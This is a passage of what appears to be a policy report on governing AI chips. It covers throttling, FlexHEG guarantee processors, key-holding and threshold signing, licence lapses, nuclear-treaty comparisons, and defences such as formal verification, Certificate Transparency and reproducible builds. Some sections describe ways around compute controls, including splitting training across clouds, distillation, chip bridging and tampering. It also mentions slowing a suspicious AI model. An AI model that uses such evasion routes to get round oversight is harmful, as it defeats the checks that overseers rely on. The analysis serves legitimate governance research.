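Another approach would let people use individual chips freely but stop them from combining enough chips to train a leading model. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, the maker links a group of chips at full speed and allows only slow connections to anything outside the group. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the chips it exchanges data with and connects to no more than a set number, which a regulator could raise for an approved owner. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters break fairly often, so owners would need a way to replace them that doesn't also let them add more.

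The US Commerce Department has asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second on data sent between a chip and any chip outside its approved group. During training, groups of chips have to share the changes they make to the model. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, one copy of the changes is two terabytes and would take 33 minutes to send at that speed. Conventional training shares changes every few seconds, so the limit would make it impractically slow.

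Newer methods share changes much less often. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was trained across several continents at sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, sending its changes at one gigabyte a second would take about 20 seconds, so the limit would hardly have slowed the project. It is unclear whether such methods can scale to the largest models, but a rule that relies on slow connections will probably become less effective as the methods improve. An owner could also tamper with just a few chips and use them as bridges between groups.

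The newest proposal would slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, 2026) presents four controls on the memory that feeds a chip's calculations. Three act on the cache, a fast store that all parts of the chip share, by reducing its size, lengthening its response time or limiting how much data it can deliver. The fourth restricts access to smaller stores next to the calculating units.

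Ma and Forzani tested the controls in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced the chip's speed by 80% when reading a prompt but had almost no effect when writing an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of answers instead. The controls settle within 80,000 clock cycles (less than a tenth of a millisecond) and need very little extra circuitry. An operator could therefore slow an AI model behaving suspiciously without shutting down other work on the chip.

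If chip speed accounted for all of GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in the AISI test, an 80% cut in speed would make a 15.4-hour attack take five times as long, or 77 hours. That could give human defenders time to respond, but an attacker who controlled five times as many chips could still try as many attacks per day. The design also relies on nobody being able to alter the hardware, and it does not specify how the chip would recognise a dangerous model. If the signal to slow down comes from outside the chip, somebody must have the authority to send it.

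### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) would combine many of these functions in one device. Ansari describes a design by Petrie and colleagues that pairs each AI chip with a "guarantee processor". All instructions and data going to or from the chip pass through this processor. The chip and processor sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure that erases the device's secret keys if someone tries to open it, and can blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

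The processor compares the chip's work with rules the parties have agreed on and issues signed statements about the result. For example, it could certify how much computing a training run used, or record fingerprints of the training data so an auditor could later confirm which data was used. It could also block work that broke a rule. The guarantee is flexible because the rules are software, which people can update without replacing the chip. It therefore matters a great deal who may change them.

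FlexHEG could even help prove that no secret training took place. If the processor accounts for everything the chip did in a month, there was no time left for it. The accounting has to be very thorough, though. If 100,000 H100s each performed 10^21 operations and 1% of the total was unaccounted for, the gap would be 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

This approach can protect the owner's privacy better than sending detailed logs to a regulator, because only the conclusion leaves the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues recommend open designs for the guarantee processor, such as OpenTitan, so that outsiders can inspect its logic. Users would still have to trust that the manufacturer built what the design specifies.

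Checks concentrated in one processor are easier to protect than checks scattered across thousands of blocks, but that processor becomes a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through another device. AI chips also produce a lot of heat, which a sealed enclosure has to let out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be.

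### What a treaty would need

The mechanisms that are ready now mostly help a government supervise companies in its own territory. Cloud providers already record who rents their chips and for how long, and can close a customer's account. Electricity meters can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is calculating. A treaty between rivals needs stronger evidence because neither side would trust the other's records, and Ansari found that the mechanisms most useful for this are the least mature. These include meters on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces a limit.

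Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that chips containing them would take four more years to become widespread. A programme begun today would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, the concentration in chipmaking that makes the plan possible may have weakened, because China is spending heavily to make its own advanced chips.

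A treaty might not need perfectly secure hardware. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty would mostly attack the software, and current techniques can stop many of these attacks. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely slow. Ansari therefore suggests making tampering leave evidence, as international nuclear inspections do, instead of making it impossible. A more serious danger is that a state could compromise a whole production run by planting a weakness during design or manufacture. Random inspections of finished chips would help, but the inspectors would have to know what to look for.

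Inspectors can already check data centres in person, which could support an early agreement. These inspections are labour-intensive, and inspectors see a site only on the day they visit. Even simple meters and seals could make visits more informative while engineers develop stronger safeguards.

### Ways around chip rules

Mechanisms that need new hardware would not affect the chips people already own. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip contained a mechanism, older chips would make up half of the total after one year and about 6% after four. But the older chips would remain just as capable. At the training speed used above, 660,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under five days. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips through software.

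Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training computation. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take less than 10^25 in four years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more universities and ordinary businesses. Developers can also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Adapting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally.

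A developer could also split the work between cloud providers. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could have been divided into 58 parts of 10^22 operations each. None of the parts would stand out unless the providers compared their records. Sharing those records would make the split detectable, but it would also let somebody see most large customers' computing.

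Secure hardware can also fail. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from trusted execution environments, whose makers often exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their security guarantees.

Training limits also have little direct effect on people who attack computers with a model that already exists. Running an attack like those in the AISI test costs a tiny fraction of what training the model costs, and an attacker could rent the computing power almost anywhere. A meter that only counted operations could not distinguish such an attack from a day of ordinary programming. Chip rules could still limit who builds the next generation of models, and slowing mechanisms might help an operator who noticed an attack under way.

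## Who would hold the keys to governed chips?

A chip that enforces rules must verify that each new rule is genuine. In the FlexHEG design, the guarantee processor beside each AI chip accepts a new rule only if it carries the right signatures. Anyone who can produce those signatures can change what all of these chips will do, including chips bought under looser rules. One signed update could cut a training limit from 10^26 operations to 10^24, exempt a favoured company, or slow a type of model used mainly by one country.

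AI chips already depend on signing keys, because their makers sign the firmware, but owners can normally choose when, or whether, to install an update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how expiring licences could remove that choice. Each licence would name the oldest version of the rules it permits, so a chip whose owner skipped an update would eventually stop working. Running such a system involves two powers, changing the rules and renewing the licences, which designers can give to different parties.

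### Four possible holders

| Key-holder | Harm it could prevent | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker | Attacks through firmware flaws, use of stolen chips | Charge for features that customers already own, favour some customers, carry out secret orders from its home government |
| One government | Smuggling, dangerous training by companies | Cut off foreign buyers, disable the chips of domestic opponents |
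| A group of states | A secret race between members, misuse by any one member | Impose rules on states outside the group, deadlock while a danger grows |
| The chip's owner | Theft and tampering, false suspicions about its own work | Drop any rule that gets in its way |

A chip maker could probably correct a faulty rule fastest, since it knows the hardware and already distributes updates, but its staff would become prime targets for spies. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers thought new chip controls were more likely to pass after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang disputes that the person is an agent, and a Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But such worries would be far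 more serious if Nvidia could switch off most of the world's AI chips.

A government has the best claim to enforce the law within its borders. But a leader with the licensing key could refuse to renew everyone else's licences, and so get the exclusive access to strong AI that worries Davidson and colleagues. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that government licences could be abused. They describe a milder control, in which a chip works only near an approved landmark server. The server's operator could choose which regions to permit but couldn't single out a device. A company with all its chips in one data centre would still be fairly easy to target.

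Owners who hold their own keys can't harm anyone else's chips, but outsiders have to trust the owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an owner could accept a rule that it could not remove until a set date, and that others could verify this. Two rival companies could each promise not to train a model using more than 10^26 operations for six months, without giving a government any keys. This would not restrain a company that refused to make the promise.

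FlexHEG's designers favour having a group of states hold the keys for international rules, because this could prevent any single holder from acting alone. How well it does so depends on which states belong to the group and how many of them must agree.

### The kill-switch dispute

Governments were arguing about off switches before anyone had built governed chips. In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for China. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the Chip Security Act, as introduced that May, as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches,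 though the bill does not require them.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied to both governments in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which he denies that the company's chips have such features and argues that they never should. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in access creates weaknesses. He approves of optional software that customers know about and control.

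A switch that could stop every Nvidia chip would attract the most capable attackers. But Reber treats secret backdoors and publicly documented controls as much the same, although a buyer can inspect a documented control, bargain over it or refuse the chip. The Clipper chip is also an imperfect comparison because it exposed private calls, while a licence can stop a chip without revealing what it was computing. Nvidia's position has since shifted somewhat, because its Fleet Intelligence software is no longer optional for many overseas cloud providers. That software does not switch chips off.

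Nvidia's denial did not satisfy China. In August 2025 news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and that Nvidia had told some suppliers to pause production. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for China. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext.

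Congress may now settle much of the question of who holds the keys by stopping sales of newer chips to China. Faisal reports that one of the bills due to join the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The United States still allows sales of the older H200 there case by case. If the ban passes, disputes over keys would mostly concern other buyers, such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states.

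### Why a buyer might refuse a well-meant mechanism

A buyer state may trust the officials who now hold the key and still refuse the chips, because their successors may not keep their promises about how to use it. India had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. The United States had agreed to supply fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, but in 1978 Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused, and France took over the supply in 1982. Foreign users of Claude had much less warning in June 2026, when an American order cut them off within a day.

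Refusing to renew licences would also do far more damage than an export ban, which does not affect chips a country already has. A country that replaces a fifth of its chips each year would still have about 80% of its computing power a year after a ban. If its chips needed new licences every three months, and the renewal dates were evenly spread, a third of them would stop working within a month of a refusal and the rest within three months. The country would have almost no time to find another supplier, so even an unspoken threat would give the key-holder a great deal of influence.

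Even if the chip's design is public, buyers need a way to check that the factory followed it. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them, but if someone had tampered with ten, the chance would be 1%. Ten devices would be far too few to train a leading model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

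An alternative proposal is for two rival blocs each to supply a guarantee processor, and for the chip to lock itself if the two disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly allow a forbidden computation, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor give a different answer.

### How many signatures?

Threshold signing makes this trade-off adjustable by requiring at least k of n key-holders to agree before a chip accepts an update. In *Technical Options*, each holder has a separate key. The chip computes the update's hash, ignores signatures from non-holders and repeat signatures from the same holder, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

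Another method splits a single key into shares. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to use it. A dealer picks a random curve that starts at the secret, such as

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²,

and keeps only remainders after division by 11. The holders receive f(1) = 1, f(2) = 10, f(3) = 1, f(4) = 7 and f(5) = 6. Any three shares determine the curve. The first three holders, for example, compute 3·1 − 3·10 + 1 = −26, which leaves 7 when reduced by 11s. Two shares fit some curve for every possible secret, so they reveal nothing. In practice, holders can use their shares to sign without ever assembling the key. Separate keys are probably better for chips, though, because everyone can see which states approved a rule.

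In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can approve a change. Any three can also block one, because their refusal leaves only two signatures. In a k-of-n scheme, any k holders can approve a change and any n − k + 1 can block it. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at n − k, which is one too few. The table shows the choices for five holders, assuming each key has an independent 5% chance of theft in a year and, separately, a 5% chance of loss.

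| Signatures required | Holders who can approve | Holders who can block | Chance that thieves can approve a change | Chance that lost keys prevent all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, a 3-of-5 scheme is about 40 times safer against theft than a single key, but only if the holders are independent. Suppose three of the five are an American chip maker, an American cloud company and an American agency. If the US government can give orders to all three, it can approve or block anything, so the scheme works like a single key even though it looks international.

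If one government controls two holders in a 3-of-5 scheme, it needs one ally to approve or block a change. In a 4-of-5 scheme, the same two holders could block every change by themselves. To prevent any government from approving or blocking changes alone in a k-of-n scheme, each must control fewer than k holders and fewer than n − k + 1. The same limits apply to the number of holders who share anything else, such as a supplier of signing equipment, because one break-in there could expose several keys.

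An update can also change who may sign future updates, so three holders could use a single update to remove the other two unless such changes need more signatures than ordinary ones. *Technical Options* suggests a supermajority for changes to the whole system and fewer signatures for adjusting a number within a set range. Changes to the list of signers should need the most signatures.

### When a refusal switches chips off

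Blocking a change is fairly harmless if the old rules continue. But if chips also need regular licences, and each licence requires three signatures, as a new rule does, any three holders can shut down every chip by doing nothing. They do not have to agree on a new rule or announce that they are punishing anyone.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major state must sign a new rule, but a majority can extend the current ones. With three blocs, two could still threaten to let the licences lapse unless the third gave in. Carrying out the threat would normally hurt those two as well, because their own chips would also stop. The threat becomes much more dangerous if one bloc has secretly found a way to free its own chips from the restrictions and can persuade or pressure another to join it in refusing renewals.

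Designers could instead let any single holder extend the current rules, so that chips would stop only if every holder refused. A state could then sign a stricter rule in public while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Remote attestation would expose this on chips that inspectors knew about, but the state could hide others by claiming they were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, but leave the details to future research. Requiring many signatures for new rules and only one for renewals still seems safer, because secret extensions would preserve rules that all the holders had once accepted, whereas a mass shutdown could disable hospitals and banks that had broken no rule.

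Permanent rules would remove the off switch, but if the rules had a flaw, nobody could force owners to install a fix. As a compromise, a chip whose licence expired could fall back on a baseline that nobody could revoke, such as unrestricted use in small clusters. *Technical Options* warns that the baseline is hard to set. If it allows too much, people can avoid the rules by letting their licences expire, and if it allows too little, it hardly differs from switching the chip off. A flaw in the baseline might also stay on some chips for as long as they worked.

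### How complete are the safeguards?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed general limits on the use of computing power to govern AI. They would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, use methods that protect privacy, and reserve controls for dangers that a government must address before they cause harm. They also propose periodic reviews of which technologies to control, and legal safeguards against misuse. FlexHEG's designers propose similar limits on scope and surveillance, along with open designs and shared control of updates.

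The clearest limit is on scope. Only specialised data-centre chips would carry the mechanism, and Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. Phones and laptops would not have the hardware, so a government couldn't extend the rules to them with an update. But it could require the hardware in future models, and somebody will have to keep redrawing the boundary as ordinary chips improve.

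The privacy safeguards have become weaker as the design has developed. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues promised that a chip would never report to anyone without its owner's permission and review. A year later, Petrie and colleagues concluded that chips alone could not check every important rule, because some things, such as malicious intent, don't show up in a calculation. Early devices would also need physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The designers have worked out fairly detailed ways to count a chip's operations without revealing what it is computing, but they have no comparable method for proving that a model is safe.

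Open designs such as OpenTitan cover the processor but not the sealed enclosure around it, which Aarne and Petrie think may need a new international design. The software for shared control is well specified, down to the code that counts signatures, but the political arrangements are mostly undefined. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto and suggest that smaller states could share one key, but they do not name the holders or explain what happens if a holder's government collapses.

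The most serious gap is the lack of a permanent limit on future rules. David Dalrymple, who originated FlexHEG, wanted a permanent layer of firmware that would reject certain updates, such as one that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues (2025) think this is probably infeasible at first, because someone would have to define a "backdoor" precisely enough, before the chip left the factory, for the chip to recognise one in any future program. They add that the states with power over the rules might not agree to limit themselves. Without such a layer, enough key-holders could agree to remove the other safeguards in the software.

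Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that the best way to preserve Dalrymple's aims may be to use the chips only for verification, with no forced updates. An owner could prove what a chip had done, but nobody could switch it off remotely. Governments could still order companies in their territory to supply the proof. Aarne and Petrie also expect such agreements to be more stable, because if one state cheats, its rival can respond at once without first breaking the restrictions on its own chips. In their simple model of two rivals, both keep to an agreement if they see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in an unrestrained race, don't value victory much more than the present balance of power, and would have at most a 75% chance of winning if they cheated first. Those figures are guesses, but the argument about response time doesn't depend on them.

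Verification would not stop a group that was indifferent to punishment. But states usually fear retaliation, so verification seems a much better starting point for agreements between them than a worldwide off switch.

### The nuclear comparison

Several researchers look to nuclear agreements for a model. Ansari cites proposals for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a chip agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gomes wants a body with a role similar to the IAEA's, partly so that countries with few data centres could keep using open-weight models under supervision.

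The earliest attempt at nuclear control failed over who should give up power first. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no state could veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. It tested a bomb in 1949. The United States would face similar suspicion today if it asked others to accept governed chips while keeping a large stock of unrestricted ones. Rivals could reduce this problem by converting equal shares of their data centres to governed chips in stages, with inspections after each.

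Inspectors from the IAEA, founded in 1957, count nuclear material, attach seals and review camera footage, but they cannot shut down a reactor. They report to a board of member states, which can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Before 1991 they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, largely because their inspections focused on sites Iraq had declared. A chip agency that only verified claims could miss undeclared data centres in the same way. If it also held the licensing keys, it could stop chips from running, a kind of power that nuclear inspectors have never had.

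The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. Other members gave up the right to build any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline. All five still have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and India has always objected to the unequal terms. A chip agreement that gave vetoes to today's leading AI powers would create a similar division, and the smaller states' shared key would help them only when they agreed with one another.

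Such a division need not last as long with chips. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, but AI chips become outdated within several years, so states could renegotiate who holds the keys with each new generation. In most other ways chips are harder to govern. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb, is based on physics. A chip looks the same whatever it has computed, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model. Seizing the chips after a violation wouldn't undo it either, because people can copy the trained model and run it elsewhere. And since most AI chips do ordinary commercial work, a mistaken shutdown would harm many people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

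States would also find it harder to leave a chip agreement with renewable licences. North Korea kept its reactor and its plutonium when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but a state that left the chip agreement could lose the use of its chips within three months. This risk would discourage members from breaking the rules, but also give many states a good reason not to join.

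## Which defences work without a single gatekeeper?

If several states shared the keys to AI chips, everyone else would still depend on those states. Other defences remove the flaws that attackers exploit, so they need nobody's approval. Where a gatekeeper remains, public records can help outsiders catch it cheating, and attestation can let users check a service before they trust it with their data.

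### Languages that prevent memory errors

Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses memory. Suppose a program written in the language C keeps a list of ten names, and a request arrives for the twelfth. C doesn't check whether the list is that long, so the program reads or overwrites whatever lies beyond it, which may be a password or the address of the program's next instruction. An attacker who chooses the request carefully can sometimes take over the machine. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the flaws it fixed each year were memory errors.

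Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors. Their compilers, which turn source code into working programs, reject some dangerous code and add checks to the rest, so a request for the twelfth name stops the program. Anyone can download a compiler and use it without permission. Google has written more and more of Android's new code in these languages while leaving most of the old code in place, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. New code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws, so a company can gain a lot without rewriting everything.

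Stopping the program is safer than letting an attacker in, but it is still a failure. CrowdStrike's Falcon crashed Windows by reading past the end of a list, and a version written in Rust might have crashed too. Memory safety also doesn't protect against stolen passwords or a program that checks the wrong person's permissions.

### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of mistake. Programmers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do, then prove that the program meets it for every input. A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq confirms each step.

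These proofs used to take a huge amount of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers later added one feature, checking the system again took about a person-year. Few companies could put that much work into checking software they update every week.

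AI models are well suited to this work because proofs are hard to write but easy to check. A model's bad attempts waste computing time, but the checker rejects them. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found an early version of Claude Code surprisingly good at proofs, but it needed an expert to manage it. Donaldson thinks the leading models of late 2025 were a sudden, large improvement. By July 2026 the best agent could prove 94% of the goals in a benchmark drawn from compilers and similar projects, according to *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026). *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents did better than specialised proof systems, so developers may not need special tools.

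Anthropic and the company Theorem then used AI to produce security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a program accepts data. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash or a memory error. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

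In November, Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, count about 6.5 million lines of proof, while the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives only a figure of over three million. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a mathematical model of the processor. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those in 130 hours, whereas reading all the proofs would take more than 15 working years.

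Both projects proved properties of the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result. Anthropic used a model of RISC-V, a type of processor that few PCs contain. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for one program on x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use.

### What a proof leaves out

A checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every name and returns an empty list would pass. The specification should also require the output to contain the same names as the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

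Mathematics has the same problem. In October, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 theorems. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that for about 38 of them, the code did not state the main result of the corresponding paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

Proofs also cover only the parts of a system that someone has modelled. The Signal proofs apply to a small test program for one-to-one messages, not to the whole library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. Anthropic's model covers only programs that do one thing at a time. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved. He adds that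 no formula captures what makes a user interface good, which matters for security because many attacks work by misleading the user.

Access to AI could bring a gatekeeper back. Donaldson notes that only people with the leading models get the savings, so a maintainer whom Anthropic or OpenAI turned away would fall behind. But anyone can run the checker on a finished proof without relying on the company that produced it, though very large proofs may need a powerful machine. The Xena Project's reviewer ran out of memory on a 13-million-line proof and had to borrow a 96-core computer. Anthropic's software proofs average about 600,000 lines per program, so people can check them one at a time.

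Getting organisations to adopt verified software will probably take longer than producing the proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that old languages such as COBOL may lack the tools needed for verification, and that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists. For example, a proof about this year's software does not protect a hospital's ten-year-old scanner.

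### How DigiNotar hid a break-in

Some security systems, such as the web's certificate system, will still need gatekeepers. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that name. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of issuers, and normally any of them can vouch for any site, so one careless issuer can put the whole web at risk.

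In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and began to make false certificates. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* counts at least 531, though DigiNotar's records were too poor to give a final number. The company knew of the break-in by July 19 and revoked some certificates, but it told nobody and missed one for Google. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reports that this certificate was in use from July 27. Whoever held it could pose as Google and read the traffic of anyone whose connection they controlled.

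The breach at DigiNotar, a certificate issuer, became public only because a user in Iran posted on a forum about a browser warning. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built a list of its own sites' keys into the browser, and the attackers' false Google certificate didn't match it. Most sites had no such protection. The attackers used the certificate to spy on about 300,000 Iranian Gmail accounts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar*. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which also supplied certificates to the Dutch government, and it went bankrupt on September 20.

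### How a public log exposes a false certificate

Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* traces the project of that name to this attack. It makes issuers act in public:

1. The issuer sends each new certificate to at least two public logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day.
3. The website presents these promises along with its certificate, and the main browsers refuse a certificate without them.
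4. Site owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request.

An intruder who issued a false Google certificate through DigiNotar today would have to record it in a public log, where Google would see it, or browsers would reject it.

The logs use hashes to prevent operators from quietly removing an entry. Let h1 to h4 be the fingerprints of four certificates. The operator combines them in pairs and signs the result:

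R = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and H(h1, h2). Anyone can combine these with h3 and compare the result with R. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. Removing or changing an old entry would change R. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, but *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* describes how independent witnesses can sign each R so that people can detect this.

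The logs have helped people catch mistakes. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had made without permission. Browsers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025 the Croatian issuer Fina made twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service. They were in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring missed them and nobody reported them until September 2025.

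Browser makers remain powerful gatekeepers. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which certificate issuers their software trusts, and Chrome alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of browsing. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust after Entrust had broken rules for years, and Entrust soon sold its certificate business. Google and Apple also decide which public certificate logs their browsers accept.

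Issuing is concentrated too, since the non-profit Let's Encrypt supplies more than half of the web's certificates. Most of its certificates last 90 days, so if it refused to renew them, the sites that use them would start to fail within weeks. But unlike the owner of a chip with an expiring licence, a site can switch to another free issuer with a small change to its settings.

### Programs that anyone can rebuild

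Publishing source code doesn't prove that the program people download came from it. In 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that intruders had tampered with the machines that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to compile its network-management product. The source code looked clean, but the finished updates contained a backdoor. SolarWinds signed them as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed them.

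Reproducible builds make this kind of tampering visible. Compiling the same source twice usually gives slightly different files, because compilers record details such as the time and folder names. Developers remove these differences so that the same source and tools produce identical files. Independent people can then compile the program and compare hashes. If five groups do this, an attacker would have to corrupt all five to hide a change, whereas a signature protects users only while one company's build machine is safe.

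Well over 90% of the packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, are now reproducible in tests. F-Droid can use reproducible builds to confirm that a developer's signed app matches its public code, and then distribute that copy instead of signing one itself. Closed programs benefit less, because only people with the source can rebuild them.

A rebuilt file can match the official one and still be malicious if the source is. In 2024 an engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on a test machine took half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux. A volunteer who had spent two years earning the project's trust had hidden it in the released source files, so anyone who rebuilt the tool from those files would have got the same backdoor. A corrupted compiler could also add the same malicious code to everybody's copy, so rebuilders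 should use different compilers where they can.

### When users check the service

Reproducible builds let people check programs they run themselves, but a cloud company could publish one program and run another. Attestation can show users which program the company is running, if the company is the one that has to attest.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the fingerprint of every production version in a public log. Before the phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation and encrypts the data so that only servers with a logged version can read it. Apple also provides a copy of the system that researchers can run on a Mac. A version altered to keep users' requests would therefore have to appear in the log, where researchers could study it.

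But Apple designs the chip, runs the servers and writes the software that does the checking. It could issue a false certificate for a chip, or send a phone an update that skipped the check. The log makes secret changes harder, but a user who doesn't trust Apple at all still can't use the service safely.

Signal's method for finding contacts divides trust between Signal and Intel. The app has to find which of a user's contacts have Signal accounts without Signal learning the whole address book. Signal compares the numbers inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, because hashing would not hide them. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second can run through every ten-digit phone number in ten seconds. The phone checks by attestation that the server runs the published program, then sends the numbers encrypted. The program also hides which parts of memory it reads, since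 Signal's administrators could otherwise work out which numbers it was looking up.

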